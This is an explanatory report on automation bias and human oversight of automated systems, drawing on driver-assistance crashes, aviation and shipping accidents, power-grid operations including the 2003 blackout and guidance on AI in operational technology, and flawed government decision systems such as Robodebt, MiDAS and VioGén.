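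On 24 February, a Honda was stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio. A driver ahead of the Ford changed lanes and avoided the Honda. The Ford's driver was following directions to a charging station, shown on the car's central screen. The car alerted him to look at the road 29 seconds before the crash and again 8 seconds before it. The Ford hit the Honda at 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone, and the Honda's driver died.

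On 3 March, a Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane of Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. The driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. Another car swerved around them, and then the Ford hit the Elantra at 72.4 mph. The crash killed the drivers of the Elantra and the Prius, one of whom was standing in the road while the other was getting out of his car.

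The NTSB calculated how far ahead each Ford driver could have seen the stationary vehicle. The table shows how long each driver had before they needed to brake, based on that distance minus the distance needed to stop under the NTSB's assumptions about emergency braking.

| Case | Clear view of the hazard | Distance needed to stop | Time left to notice and react |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Antonio, 74.7 mph | 1,300 feet (12 seconds) | 208 feet | 10 seconds |
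| Philadelphia, 71 mph | 524 feet (5 seconds) | 189 feet | 3.2 seconds |
| Philadelphia, at the 45 mph limit | 524 feet (7.9 seconds) | 81 feet | 6.7 seconds |

The San Antonio driver had far longer than the average takeover time. In Philadelphia, 3.2 seconds would barely have been enough for an average driver responding to an alert, and the car that swerved may have blocked the driver's view for part of that time. At the speed limit, an attentive driver would probably have at least started braking or steering.

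### Why the cars did not brake

Ford designed its cruise control to ignore stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph. At long range, the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge support for a stopped car, and braking suddenly for no reason is dangerous too. The owner's manual gave general warnings about cruise control but didn't mention this limit.

Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, was switched on in both cars, but it would act only at the highest confidence rating, five out of five. In Philadelphia, the sensors registered the stationary Elantra only 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of zero. In San Antonio, the part of the car that should have recorded this information saved no data from the crash.

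These failures were silent, and they came from the same compromise as Uber's one-second pause. Designers reduced false alarms and relied on the driver to handle the hazards the car would then miss. From September 2029, a federal rule will require most new cars to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, even at night. Between 62 and 90 mph, the brakes will have to activate but won't have to reduce the speed by any set amount.

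### How the distraction timer worked

A camera on the steering column tracked the driver's eyes and head. If the driver looked away from the road for five continuous seconds, the car gave an alert. Any look at the road lasting 0.2 seconds or more reset the timer.

In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver looked at the screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and back at the road after each, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. His eyes were off the road for four of the five seconds, but each glance back reset the timer before it reached two seconds, so the software classified him as attentive. Under this rule, a driver could repeatedly look away for 4.9 seconds and glance back for 0.2 without triggering the alert, though they would be watching the road only 4 percent of the time.

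People often miss rare hazards in such short glances. In one laboratory study that the NTSB cites, people who saw brief driving clips missed 57 percent of sudden, obvious hazards when only 1 percent of the clips contained one.

In the Philadelphia crash, the camera recorded that the driver's eyes were on the road for all of the last five seconds. A still image showed her holding a dark rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. The camera faced her from below, so it could measure the direction of her gaze but couldn't see what was between her and the windscreen. Investigators put another driver in the same position in a similar car and asked him to look at a phone. The software classified his gaze as "Front Windshield" whether he held the phone upright or sideways.

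The NTSB never gained access to the Philadelphia driver's phone, and her records show no call or text at the time of the crash. The test therefore shows only that she could have used the phone without an alert.

### Alcohol, speed and Ford's reply

Both crashes had causes besides complacency. The NTSB estimated the Philadelphia driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, roughly twice the legal standard of 0.08. She also had cannabis in her blood, which may have worsened her impairment. The car was going about 27 mph over the limit. Ford's speed-limiting feature was almost certainly off, and even if on, it could have allowed 65 mph in that work zone. With so many causes, nobody can say how much overreliance on BlueCruise contributed to the crash.

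The San Antonio crash is better evidence of overreliance, because police found no sign that the Ford's driver was drunk. He had driven the car nearly 12,000 miles and seemed to understand the system. The NTSB inferred overreliance from his repeated long glances away from the road, but it did not base this on a comparison with how he drove without BlueCruise, and people also look at navigation screens when they drive manually. The driver of the stationary Honda had a blood alcohol level of about 0.3, which may explain why he had stopped there.

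In a statement printed by ArcaMax, Ford said that the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and that alcohol was a key factor in "these incidents". The claim about alcohol is misleading for the San Antonio crash, where the only drunk driver was in the other car. The lack of equipment failures is also little reassurance, because the distraction timer and the cruise control worked as Ford had designed them to. Ford promised to take the recommendations "under serious consideration".

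In letters in April, the NTSB (2026) asked Ford to make its monitoring system detect repeated short glances away and phones held in the line of sight. It also asked Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use and to set tighter speed limits for the system. It asked NHTSA to require better driver monitoring, crash recording and automatic crash notification in all new cars with Level 2 systems, and asked the Department of Transportation for design guidelines. The NTSB can't compel any of them to act. NHTSA, which can order recalls, had three open investigations into BlueCruise at the time, according to CBT News.

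Crash notification matters because nobody knows how often these crashes happen. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB. By the end of 2025, Tesla had filed 2,439 crash reports under NHTSA's rules and Ford had filed 35. Much of the gap probably exists because Tesla's cars report crashes automatically.

Ford's 35 reports include three fatal crashes. Dnistran reports in *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* that drivers had covered a billion hands-free miles by autumn 2026. American roads average about 12 deaths per billion miles, so these figures don't suggest that BlueCruise is unusually deadly. They can't show that it is safe either, because the hands-free miles were driven on highways, which are safer than other roads, and Ford may not know of every crash.

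### Does monitoring the driver work?

Euro NCAP, Europe's car-safety testing programme, requires stricter monitoring for its top rating. A car must warn a driver who looks away for three seconds at a stretch or for a total of ten seconds in any thirty, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The San Antonio driver had looked away for between 14 and 20 of the last 30 seconds, so a car that met this standard should have warned him about the short glances too. It is less clear whether another warning would have helped, since he had already had two and gone back to the screen.

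Many cars on sale have inadequate safeguards. In March 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, rated the safeguards in 14 partial automation systems and gave 11 of them, including BlueCruise, its lowest rating. The European Union has required distraction warnings in all new cars since July 2026.

Field studies suggest that drivers adapt to the warnings. Alexandra Mueller and colleagues at IIHS followed 14 people who drove a Tesla with Autopilot, which gave a warning roughly every 3.2 miles. With practice, the drivers responded before the warnings escalated, but they also took their hands off the wheel again sooner. They may have learned to keep the warnings from escalating without supervising Autopilot any better.

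Even a driver who watches the road may not intervene. In 2018, Trent Victor and colleagues put 76 people on a test track in a car that steered and braked so well that it seemed fully reliable. Reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. At the end, the car failed to avoid an obstacle, and 21 of the 76 hit it while looking straight at it. Many had expected the car to deal with it, an expectation that a driver-monitoring camera can't detect.

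It is also unclear whether partial automation makes driving safer. IIHS found that Nissan and BMW models with Level 2 systems crashed no less often than similar cars with only crash-avoidance features such as emergency braking. Those cars dated from 2013 to 2019, so newer systems may do better, but more capable automation can also weaken supervision. Another study that the NTSB cites found that drivers did more unrelated tasks with a later version of one manufacturer's system, which could steer for longer without interruption. Ford now plans a version of BlueCruise that handles merges and interchanges under driver supervision, according to Levin's *Ford Is Coming For Tesla FSD. So Is Everyone Else*.

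### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

Ships and aircraft had similar failures long before cars did. The classic cases involved ordinary automation rather than AI, but their lessons apply to AI when the person has the same task.

In June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with about 1,500 people on board. Less than an hour into the voyage, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading without correcting for wind or current. It chirped for about a second and showed "DR" in small letters on its display. The autopilot steered by the estimated position for about 34 hours, until the ship ran aground near Nantucket, 17 miles off course, with no injuries.

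The officers plotted the ship's position every hour, but they took it from the same GPS receiver that was wrong. A separate radio navigation system on the bridge had the correct position, but they treated it as a backup to use only if the GPS failed. One officer saw a buoy on the radar and mistook it for the one he expected. Another couldn't find the next buoy but reported that he had seen it, because the GPS showed the ship on course.

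The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on the automation, along with poor training and poor design. The accident also shows that frequent checks help little if they rely on the same faulty source as the machine. A doctor has the same problem when checking an AI summary against other text produced from the same wrong record.

### Air France 447

The Royal Majesty's crew had more than a day to notice the problem, but the crew of Air France flight 447, from Rio de Janeiro to Paris in June 2009, knew at once that something was wrong. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected at 35,000 feet while the captain was resting. The two co-pilots had to fly by hand, at night, with unreliable speed readings and flight controls that had lost some of their normal protections.

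The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The correct response to a stall is to lower the nose, but he mostly kept pulling back. The airspeed readings had been wrong for only about a minute. The aircraft hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

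French investigators found that the co-pilots had never trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings. The stall warning was also confusing. It stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computer treated it as invalid, so lowering the nose could restart it.

The pilots had to take over from the automation a task they rarely practised, at the moment when it was hardest, as Bainbridge had predicted. The problem wasn't complacency, and better monitoring of the pilots' attention would not have helped.

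### Why the 737 MAX is a different case

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The main failures were in Boeing's design and in what it told pilots and regulators, although people often cite the crashes as examples of overreliance on automation. Boeing had added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS used one sensor at a time and could activate repeatedly. Boeing left it out of the pilots' manual, so the crew of Lion Air 610, the first flight to crash, had no reason to know it existed.

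MCAS worked only when the autopilot was off, so the pilots in both Boeing 737 MAX crashes were flying by hand when it activated, rather than passively relying on automation. On each flight, a false sensor reading caused MCAS to push the nose down. The Lion Air captain countered it more than 20 times before the crew lost control.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. A US House committee reported in 2020 that, in a 2012 simulator test, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds and had judged the outcome catastrophic. The overreliance was more Boeing's than the pilots', since the company counted on them to catch a fault it hadn't told them about. Poor maintenance and some of the crews' actions also contributed to the crashes. Before the aircraft returned to service, Boeing made MCAS compare two sensors and limited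 its power, and US regulators required simulator training.

### What aviation changed

After Air France 447 and a crash near Buffalo, New York, earlier in 2009, US regulators required airlines to train pilots in simulators to recover from full stalls, handle unreliable airspeed, and fly departures and arrivals by hand. Airlines had until 2019 to comply. In 2013, regulators also urged airlines to let pilots fly manually more often on ordinary flights.

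There is reasonable evidence that practice affects how well pilots fly by hand. Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann (2016) tested 126 airline pilots on a manual approach in a simulator and found that recent practice mattered more than total experience. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings, did worse than short-haul pilots. But Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) found that 16 pilots had kept their hand-flying skills fairly well. These pilots had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a moving map and recognising instrument failures. Pilots may therefore need to practise these mental tasks as well as flying by hand.

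Surprise also affects how pilots handle emergencies. In a 2013 study, Casner and colleagues gave 18 pilots familiar emergencies at unexpected moments, and the pilots responded more slowly and less consistently than in the standard tests. Annemarie Landman and colleagues (2018) trained 20 pilots with either predictable or varied and unpredictable scenarios. The pilots who trained with unpredictable scenarios did better in a later surprise test.

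All of this evidence comes from simulators. Fatal airline accidents are so rare, and so much else has changed since 2009, that accident rates can't show how much the new training has helped. US government auditors reported in 2016 that the country's regulators didn't know how often airline pilots flew by hand.

Car drivers get far less preparation than pilots for supervising automation. Kahn and colleagues point out that Tesla's 2023 recall came with a written summary that owners could skip, and no training.

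## What happens when grid and plant operators rely on automated systems?

A grid operator's equipment is spread over thousands of square miles, so the operator learns almost everything about it through a computer and, unlike a driver looking through the windscreen, can't check most of it by eye. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) puts the number of control centres for the US high-voltage network at about 140, including backups. These centres process data from hundreds of thousands of substations every few seconds.

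Grid operators keep supply equal to demand, hold voltage and frequency within limits, and reroute power when a line or generator fails. They also have to prepare for future failures. Under a rule called N-1, the grid must always be able to lose any one line or generator without overloading the rest.

Software does most of the calculation for grid operators. SCADA systems collect readings from the field. A state estimator combines them with a model of the network to work out voltages and power flows, including in places without sensors. Contingency analysis then removes each major line or generator from the model in turn and lists the overloads that would follow. If any of these would be dangerous, the operator can change what power stations produce or, as a last resort, cut off some customers. Operators in refineries, waterworks and nuclear plants do a similar job on a smaller site, watching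 pressures, temperatures and flows.

### Where the AI is

Engineers describe industrial networks with the Purdue model, which runs from the machinery at Level 0 to the company's offices at Levels 4 and 5. The table condenses a list of current and possible AI uses from *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with Australia's ASD and partners in five other countries.

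| Purdue level | What is there | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and other field devices | Supplying data to train models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small models that detect anomalies or balance load |
| 2 | Supervision of one process, including SCADA | Spotting early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Supervision of a whole site | Predicting maintenance needs, advising operators |
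| 4 and 5 | Office and business networks | Language models and agents that handle workflows and analyse exported data |

The level shows where a model runs but not whether it can act on equipment. A Level 3 model that recommends a repair date changes nothing until someone schedules the repair, while a Level 1 model that balances load acts by itself. An AI agent on the office network normally can't operate a circuit breaker, but it could if someone let it send commands to the levels below.

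Advice can also do harm, and some kinds are easier to check than others. Operators can compare a demand forecast for 6 p.m. with the actual demand at that time, so they soon learn how good the forecasts are. Maintenance advice is harder to check because once a crew has replaced a part, nobody finds out whether it would have failed. In a fictional example of a model that predicts generator failures, CISA and its partners list only the risk of replacing equipment too early. A missed failure could be worse, especially if staff inspect the generator less often because they trust the model.

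### What grid operators are using

Most of the published examples are tools that make forecasts or recommendations. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, describes two in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) that forecast how much charge the state's batteries will hold and how much power large flexible customers will use, from two hours to a week ahead. ERCOT was also developing a tool to find errors in the data behind market prices, because some errors could go unnoticed for more than six months.

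In August 2025, ERCOT was still only proposing to use language models. It suggested that they could recommend emergency actions, such as cutting off some customers to save the rest of the grid. But it acknowledged that they lack safety guardrails and training data specific to power systems, and aren't adapted to the physics of the grid. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, concluded from its own trials that AI's potential "will not be fully realized overnight", according to *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

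In 2025 California's grid operator, CAISO, began a pilot of software from the vendor OATI that uses language models to read and summarise reports of planned equipment outages. OATI's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* describes a 2026 panel where CAISO discussed its experience, although OATI has an interest in presenting such projects well. Britain's system operator uses machine-learned solar forecasts. The Dutch-German operator TenneT has tested a tool that recommends ways to switch lines and relieve congestion, and operators decide whether to follow its recommendations.

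The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes mandatory standards for the grid, has published a white paper on AI in real-time operations, but it isn't binding. NERC's mandatory cybersecurity standards mostly predate generative AI and contain nothing for or against it, as a post on Energy Central points out. They still affect the use of AI, though. ERCOT, for example, lists them as a reason it can't freely use cloud computing, which many AI products need.

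### The blackout of August 2003

The best-documented case of grid operators relying on a system that had silently failed involved conventional software, not AI. The operators worked for FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility whose control system dated from 1995. This account follows *August 14th Blackout*, the official investigation published in 2004 by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force.

Shortly after 14:14 on 14 August, FirstEnergy's alarm program stalled while processing an alarm. New data queued behind it, and operators received no further alarms. The software had no way to notify them that its alarms had stopped. The rest of the system kept collecting valid readings, so an operator who knew about the fault could have searched the screens by hand.

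At 14:41 the server running the alarm program failed. A backup server took over with the program still stalled, then failed 13 minutes later. The servers automatically paged FirstEnergy's computer staff, who restarted the first server by 15:08. Their diagnostics showed everything running, but the alarms were still frozen, and the staff didn't check with the control room. While both servers were down, operators' screens could take up to 59 seconds to refresh instead of the usual one to three. Paper chart recorders kept scrolling and drew flat lines, which nobody seems to have noticed.

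Meanwhile, power lines were touching trees that FirstEnergy had allowed to grow too tall. Three major lines disconnected, or "tripped", at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41. None was carrying more than its emergency limit, and the first was at only 44 percent of its limit. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. People elsewhere noticed some of the effects and called the control room.

| Time | What the callers reported | Response at FirstEnergy |
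|---|---|---|
| 14:32 | AEP, a neighbouring utility, asked about a shared line that had tripped and reconnected | Operators had no alarm for it and did not pursue it |
| 15:19 | AEP called again, with confirmation from its equipment | An operator replied that there had been no alarm, so there was no problem |
| From 15:35 | Two power plants and another FirstEnergy control centre reported disturbances | Operators suspected a fault on someone else's system |
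| 15:42 | A nuclear plant called again about voltage swings | An operator told the computer staff that nothing seemed to be updating |

The operators had worked without alarms for 88 minutes by the Task Force's times, or more than 90 according to NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), when FirstEnergy's computer staff discussed a full restart with them. The staff decided against it because the grid was already precarious and a restart would have left the operators with even less information.

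The regional coordinator, MISO, should have provided a second check. That afternoon, one of its analysts had corrected a data error in the state estimator, forgotten to turn its automatic runs back on, and gone to lunch. Staff discovered this at about 14:40, but another wrong entry kept the estimator from working for another hour. MISO received signals that breakers had opened on FirstEnergy's lines, but its screens didn't show which line each breaker belonged to. Staff had to look that up, and they missed the signals.

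By about 15:46, only cutting at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron might have prevented the blackout, and even that may already have been too late. Smaller lines were failing under the extra load. At 16:06 another major line tripped, cutting the remaining high-voltage path from eastern to northern Ohio, and power surged onto other routes. Protective equipment disconnected lines and generators across the region, and within about seven minutes the cascade was largely over. It cut power to 50 million people in eight US states and Canada, according to The Register (2004).

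The alarm failure took away time in which people could still have acted, but it was not the only cause of the blackout. FirstEnergy hadn't trimmed its trees, didn't routinely run contingency analysis, and had given its operators no simulator training for emergencies. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force also found that the grid was already vulnerable before the alarms stopped.

### Why the phone calls didn't help sooner

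The operators treated the lack of alarms as evidence that the callers were wrong. That may have been reasonable after one call. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the alarms have failed and are hiding a real fault, and a 1 in 100 chance that an outside caller will report a fault that isn't there. After one report, a mistaken caller is ten times as likely as a failed alarm system. But if a second, independent caller also reports a fault, the chance that both are mistaken is 1 in 10,000, so a failed alarm system is ten times as likely as two mistaken callers.

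By 15:42 FirstEnergy had heard from at least five sources, but the Task Force found that operators rarely shared what they heard. They kept separate handwritten logs, and one of them worked across the hall. An operator who knew of only one or two calls had much less reason to doubt the alarms than the operators had collectively. The alarm software had also failed before, which should have made them quicker to suspect it.

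The silence also misled AEP, whose staff treated the evidence from their own equipment as a "fluke" after FirstEnergy said for the second time that nothing was wrong.

Engineers later traced the stall to a race condition, a bug in which two processes use the same data at once and the result depends on their timing. GE, which made the software, said it had run for more than three million hours without anyone seeing the bug. Its long record of good performance therefore didn't show that operators could safely take the absence of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong.

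All of this applies to AI that filters or raises alarms, because operators would take a lack of alarms to mean that nothing is wrong. FirstEnergy could have caught its failure by sending a test alarm every minute and checking that it arrived, but an AI filter could pass that test and still hide a kind of alarm that it has wrongly learned to treat as unimportant. To find such errors, engineers would have to test the filter on many kinds of simulated faults and regularly compare the alarms it hides with what happened on the grid.

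### Too many alarms

Operators can also miss a fault because they have too many alarms. Two widely used industry guides, EEMUA 191 in Britain and ISA-18.2 in the United States, treat an average of one alarm every ten minutes as acceptable for one operator and about two as the most one person can manage. More than ten in ten minutes is an alarm flood. These benchmarks are rules of thumb, and some alarms take far longer to deal with than others.

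In an emergency, alarms can come far faster than operators can handle them. Before an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, or about one every two seconds. The refinery used conventional automation, but the same thing can happen just as easily when AI does the detecting, because one fault can disturb many pieces of equipment and each sets off its own alarm.

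A more accurate detector can increase the operator's alarm load if it also checks more equipment. Suppose a utility's old detector checks 500 transformers every hour and gives a false alarm in 0.2 percent of checks, or one an hour. The utility replaces it with an AI detector that has half the false-alarm rate but checks 5,000 devices every hour. The new detector gives five false alarms an hour, so false alarms alone nearly reach the acceptable load of six alarms an hour.

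Correct alarms can be a burden too. A model may predict that a pump will need a new bearing in 30 days, which helps a maintenance planner but distracts an operator who is trying to prevent a blackout. A warning's usefulness therefore depends on who receives it as well as on its accuracy.

A working group on AI in grid operation at CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, listed data overload and operators' growing cognitive load among the problems AI could help with. CISA and its partners list cognitive load among AI's risks, because false alarms distract operators and can lead them into further errors. AI can reduce cognitive load in some cases and add to it in others. An AI that groups 200 related alarms into one message, "line 14 has failed", reduces the load. But if it groups an unrelated second fault with them, the operator may never see that fault.

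### How little is known about operators and AI

The alarm benchmarks and the 2003 blackout are not enough to calculate how often grid operators catch errors made by automated systems. Measuring this requires experiments in which operators receive some wrong advice, like those done with radiologists, and there is little published evidence of this kind.

Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, tested a neural network that suggests how to prevent overloads if a piece of equipment fails. They recorded how long each problem took, the participant's heart rhythm as a sign of mental effort, and answers to a questionnaire about trust. Because there is usually more than one good way to prevent an overload, they scored decisions by how far the grid remained outside its limits and how many changes the participant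 had made to fix it, rather than as right or wrong.

The study reports results from a single pilot participant. That is enough to demonstrate a method for giving developers quick feedback, which was the study's purpose, but not to estimate how often operators in general would follow bad advice. Even a precise estimate for one person would need many trials. If an operator rejected six of ten wrong recommendations, the 95 percent confidence interval for that operator's catch rate would run from about 26 to 88 percent.

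The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has also studied whether experts can tell when a model is likely to be wrong. *An Electric Grid That Thinks Ahead* (2024) reports that an algorithm trained on data from the eastern US grid was 85 percent reliable. Confidence scores that drew on experts' judgement of the data predicted some of the model's behaviour that the model's own scores missed. This is encouraging, but it doesn't test what an operator would do with a wrong recommendation during a busy shift.

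### Nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators have so far adapted their existing approach to safety, which sets stricter requirements where a failure could do more harm. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2023 strategic plan for AI describes four levels of use. The system helps a person decide at the first two levels, decides under human supervision at the third, and acts without human intervention at the fourth. In 2024 the American, British and Canadian regulators jointly published principles that address both the consequences of an AI failure and how much autonomy the system has.

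Early uses of AI in nuclear plants have been modest. The Diablo Canyon plant in California introduced a generative AI tool in 2024 to help staff search technical documents. The industry has reason to be careful about what operators infer from a display. During the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which involved conventional controls, a light went out to show that a relief valve had received the signal to close. Operators thought the valve had closed, but it was stuck open and leaked coolant for more than two hours.

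### The December 2025 guidance

The voluntary guidance from CISA and its partners covers all operational technology, including the systems that run power, water and factories. The agencies warn that operators who depend on AI may miss safety information when the AI misses it. They also warn that operators may lose skills, and that models may become less accurate when a plant changes how it works. They say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

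The agencies want operators to check AI output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses. This would have helped on the Royal Majesty, whose officers kept checking the ship's position against the same faulty GPS. The agencies also want organisations to log the AI's inputs and outputs, learn when it tends to fail, and compare its false alarms with the number of real events. Organisations should first test the AI away from live equipment, and their supplier contracts should let them switch AI features off.

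The agencies are more cautious about AI that acts on equipment, because a problem can grow before anyone notices it. They recommend limiting such control unless a person is in the loop, but that person can't approve every action when a grid can collapse in seconds. In the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, which investigators attributed to a failure to control voltage, the final collapse took about half a minute. For AI that changes control logic, the agencies suggest safety thresholds and other points at which a person can intervene, which engineers can set in advance.

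If the AI performs badly, the plant should return to conventional automation or manual control. The agencies ask organisations to decide beforehand what level of performance will trigger the switch, and to add AI failures to their emergency plans. They also recommend sending data out of the control network without giving the AI a permanent connection back into it, which limits what a faulty or hacked model can reach.

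Manual control works as a fallback only if enough people on each shift can still do it. The agencies recommend training to maintain those skills, but they don't set a minimum amount of practice or a test that operators must pass. A utility could therefore have a written procedure for switching off its AI but no evidence that its night shift could run the grid without it.

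## Why have officials let wrong automated decisions stand?

An official who reviews a benefit decision usually has more time than a driver or a grid operator, and can often phone the claimant. Even so, wrong automated decisions have stood for years in several countries. Automation bias can explain this only if an official reviewed the decision, had evidence against it and was free to change it. In the best-known scandals, at least one of these conditions was often missing. Australia and Michigan removed the human check, Polish and Spanish staff had discretion but rarely used it, and Dutch rules and incentives discouraged staff from questioning decisions.

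Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that in armed forces, a flawed system can do harm because of senior leaders' decisions rather than an operator's automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, add that automation bias is hard to prove in any given case, partly because there is often no agreed right answer to compare the decision with.

### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover supposed benefit overpayments dating back to 2010–11. It used simple arithmetic, not AI. People on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, and the software compared these reports with the tax office's record of their annual income. If the two differed and the person supplied no other evidence, the software typically spread the annual figure evenly over the year. Peter Whiteford explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use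 of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that this method is unlikely to be accurate for students and others without steady full-time work.

Suppose the benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. (The real rules were more complicated.) A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job and receives the full A$550 for the other 13 fortnights. She owes nothing, but her annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, and someone who earned that much would lose A$450 of the benefit. The software calculates an overpayment of A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights, and the agency bills her A$5,850.

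A payslip or a call to her employer would have exposed the mistake. Before Robodebt, staff usually made such checks, which limited them to about 20,000 cases a year. The scheme dropped most of the checks and left recipients to prove they owed nothing, sometimes with payslips several years old. At its peak, it started about 20,000 cases a week.

Officials let Robodebt's wrong decisions stand mainly because of policy and a disregard for the law. Automation bias explains little, because the scheme's design had removed the person who might have deferred to the computer. According to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, the social services department repeatedly warned in January and February 2015 that the plan might need new legislation. The proposal that went to cabinet did not disclose the intended use of averaging. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme later found that the proposal was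 misleading and that averaging, as the scheme used it, was neither accurate nor lawful.

Public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, but the government kept the robodebt scheme until November 2019, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) recounts. By then the scheme had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million in compensation.

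A learned model might have estimated fortnightly earnings better than an average does. It would still have caused the same kind of harm, on a smaller scale, if the agency had treated the estimates as facts and sent out bills without checking.

### MiDAS

Michigan's MiDAS, also ordinary automation, demanded money back and accused people of fraud. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases between late 2013 and mid-2015. The state reviewed some of them and found that 93 percent of the fraud findings were wrong. According to the Associated Press (2017), that error rate was for cases the computer had decided.

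MiDAS often accused people without all the information it needed because of a fault in importing data, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. The software also spread earnings over a whole quarter, much as Robodebt spread them over a year, and it could treat a failure to answer its questionnaire as grounds for a fraud finding. Penalties could reach four times the disputed amount.

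A fuller state review in 2017 found that 85 percent of the 40,195 fraud findings made by the computer alone were wrong, compared with 44 percent of the 22,589 in which a person played some part. Human involvement may have prevented many false accusations, but the state had not divided the cases at random, so those that reached a person may have differed in other ways. Even 44 percent is a very high error rate for accusations of fraud. Staff may have deferred to the computer in some of those cases or had the same incomplete data.

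The agency said in autumn 2015 that employees would start to double-check MiDAS's findings, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). By then the system had been running for about two years.

### Profiling the unemployed in Poland

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. The program used a fixed scoring formula, though some writers have mistaken it for AI. A clerk interviewed each person and entered answers to 16 questions. The software combined these with eight facts already on file, such as age and education, scored the answers and recommended a profile. The clerk could choose another profile but had to justify the change.

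Clerks changed fewer than 4 percent of the recommendations. According to HIIG, a German internet research institute, 2 percent of the unemployed were in profile I, 65 percent in profile II and 33 percent in profile III. People in profile III had no access to most of the regular programmes.

The clerks' low rate of changes matters more because the scores were poor. *Are the algorithms misleading?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) found that the data were unreliable, that the designers had misapplied a psychometric model, and that they had fitted the formula to assumptions made in advance. The ministry had tuned the formula on pilot data to put about 60 percent of people in profile II and 20 percent in each of the others. A person's profile therefore depended partly on how the ministry wanted to divide its budget.

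The clerks did not necessarily believe the scores. In an official evaluation reported in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, 44 percent of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work. Some clerks also adjusted the answers they entered until the software recommended the profile they wanted. The official count of overrides missed these cases, so it understates how often clerks disagreed with the software.

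Clerks also had practical reasons to accept a profile. They didn't have to explain why they agreed with it, their caseloads were heavy, and job centres had few places to offer even to people in the right profile. *How Context Matters*, a study of the Polish system, groups the influences on oversight into policy, organisation, profession and technology. Training clerks to recognise automation bias would not have changed most of these influences.

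### VioGén

In Spain, the police rate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. Officers answer 35 questions about the case, and a system called VioGén adds up the weighted answers to produce a risk level. The version in use until 2025 had five levels, from "unappreciated" to "extreme". Higher levels bring more police protection, and officers can raise the level but not lower it. VioGén uses a statistical formula rather than machine learning, but the officer has the same task as someone who reviews an AI risk score.

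Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) reports that officers kept the computer's rating in 95 percent of cases. Eticas took this figure from a 2014 study, so it predates several revisions of the system. Later writers often present it as the audit's own finding, as Sanz Gallardo (2026) does in *AI that suggests solutions*.

The figure also can't show how many errors officers missed. If 10 percent of ratings were too low and officers raised 5 percent of all ratings, they could have corrected anywhere from none of the errors to half of them.

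There is better evidence that some ratings were dangerously low. In 2024 the New York Times reported on a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom the police had assessed with VioGén. The system had rated 55 of them at low or negligible risk. (Sanz Gallardo gives this as 55 of 247, but 247 is the number of women killed after an assessment, and the review covered only 98 of them.) Lobna Hemid, whose husband killed her in 2022, had a low rating.

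The ratings did carry some information. Women in the two lowest levels made up more than half of the reviewed deaths, but those levels held about 87 percent of active cases in 2021, so women in them seem to have been less likely to be killed than women rated higher.

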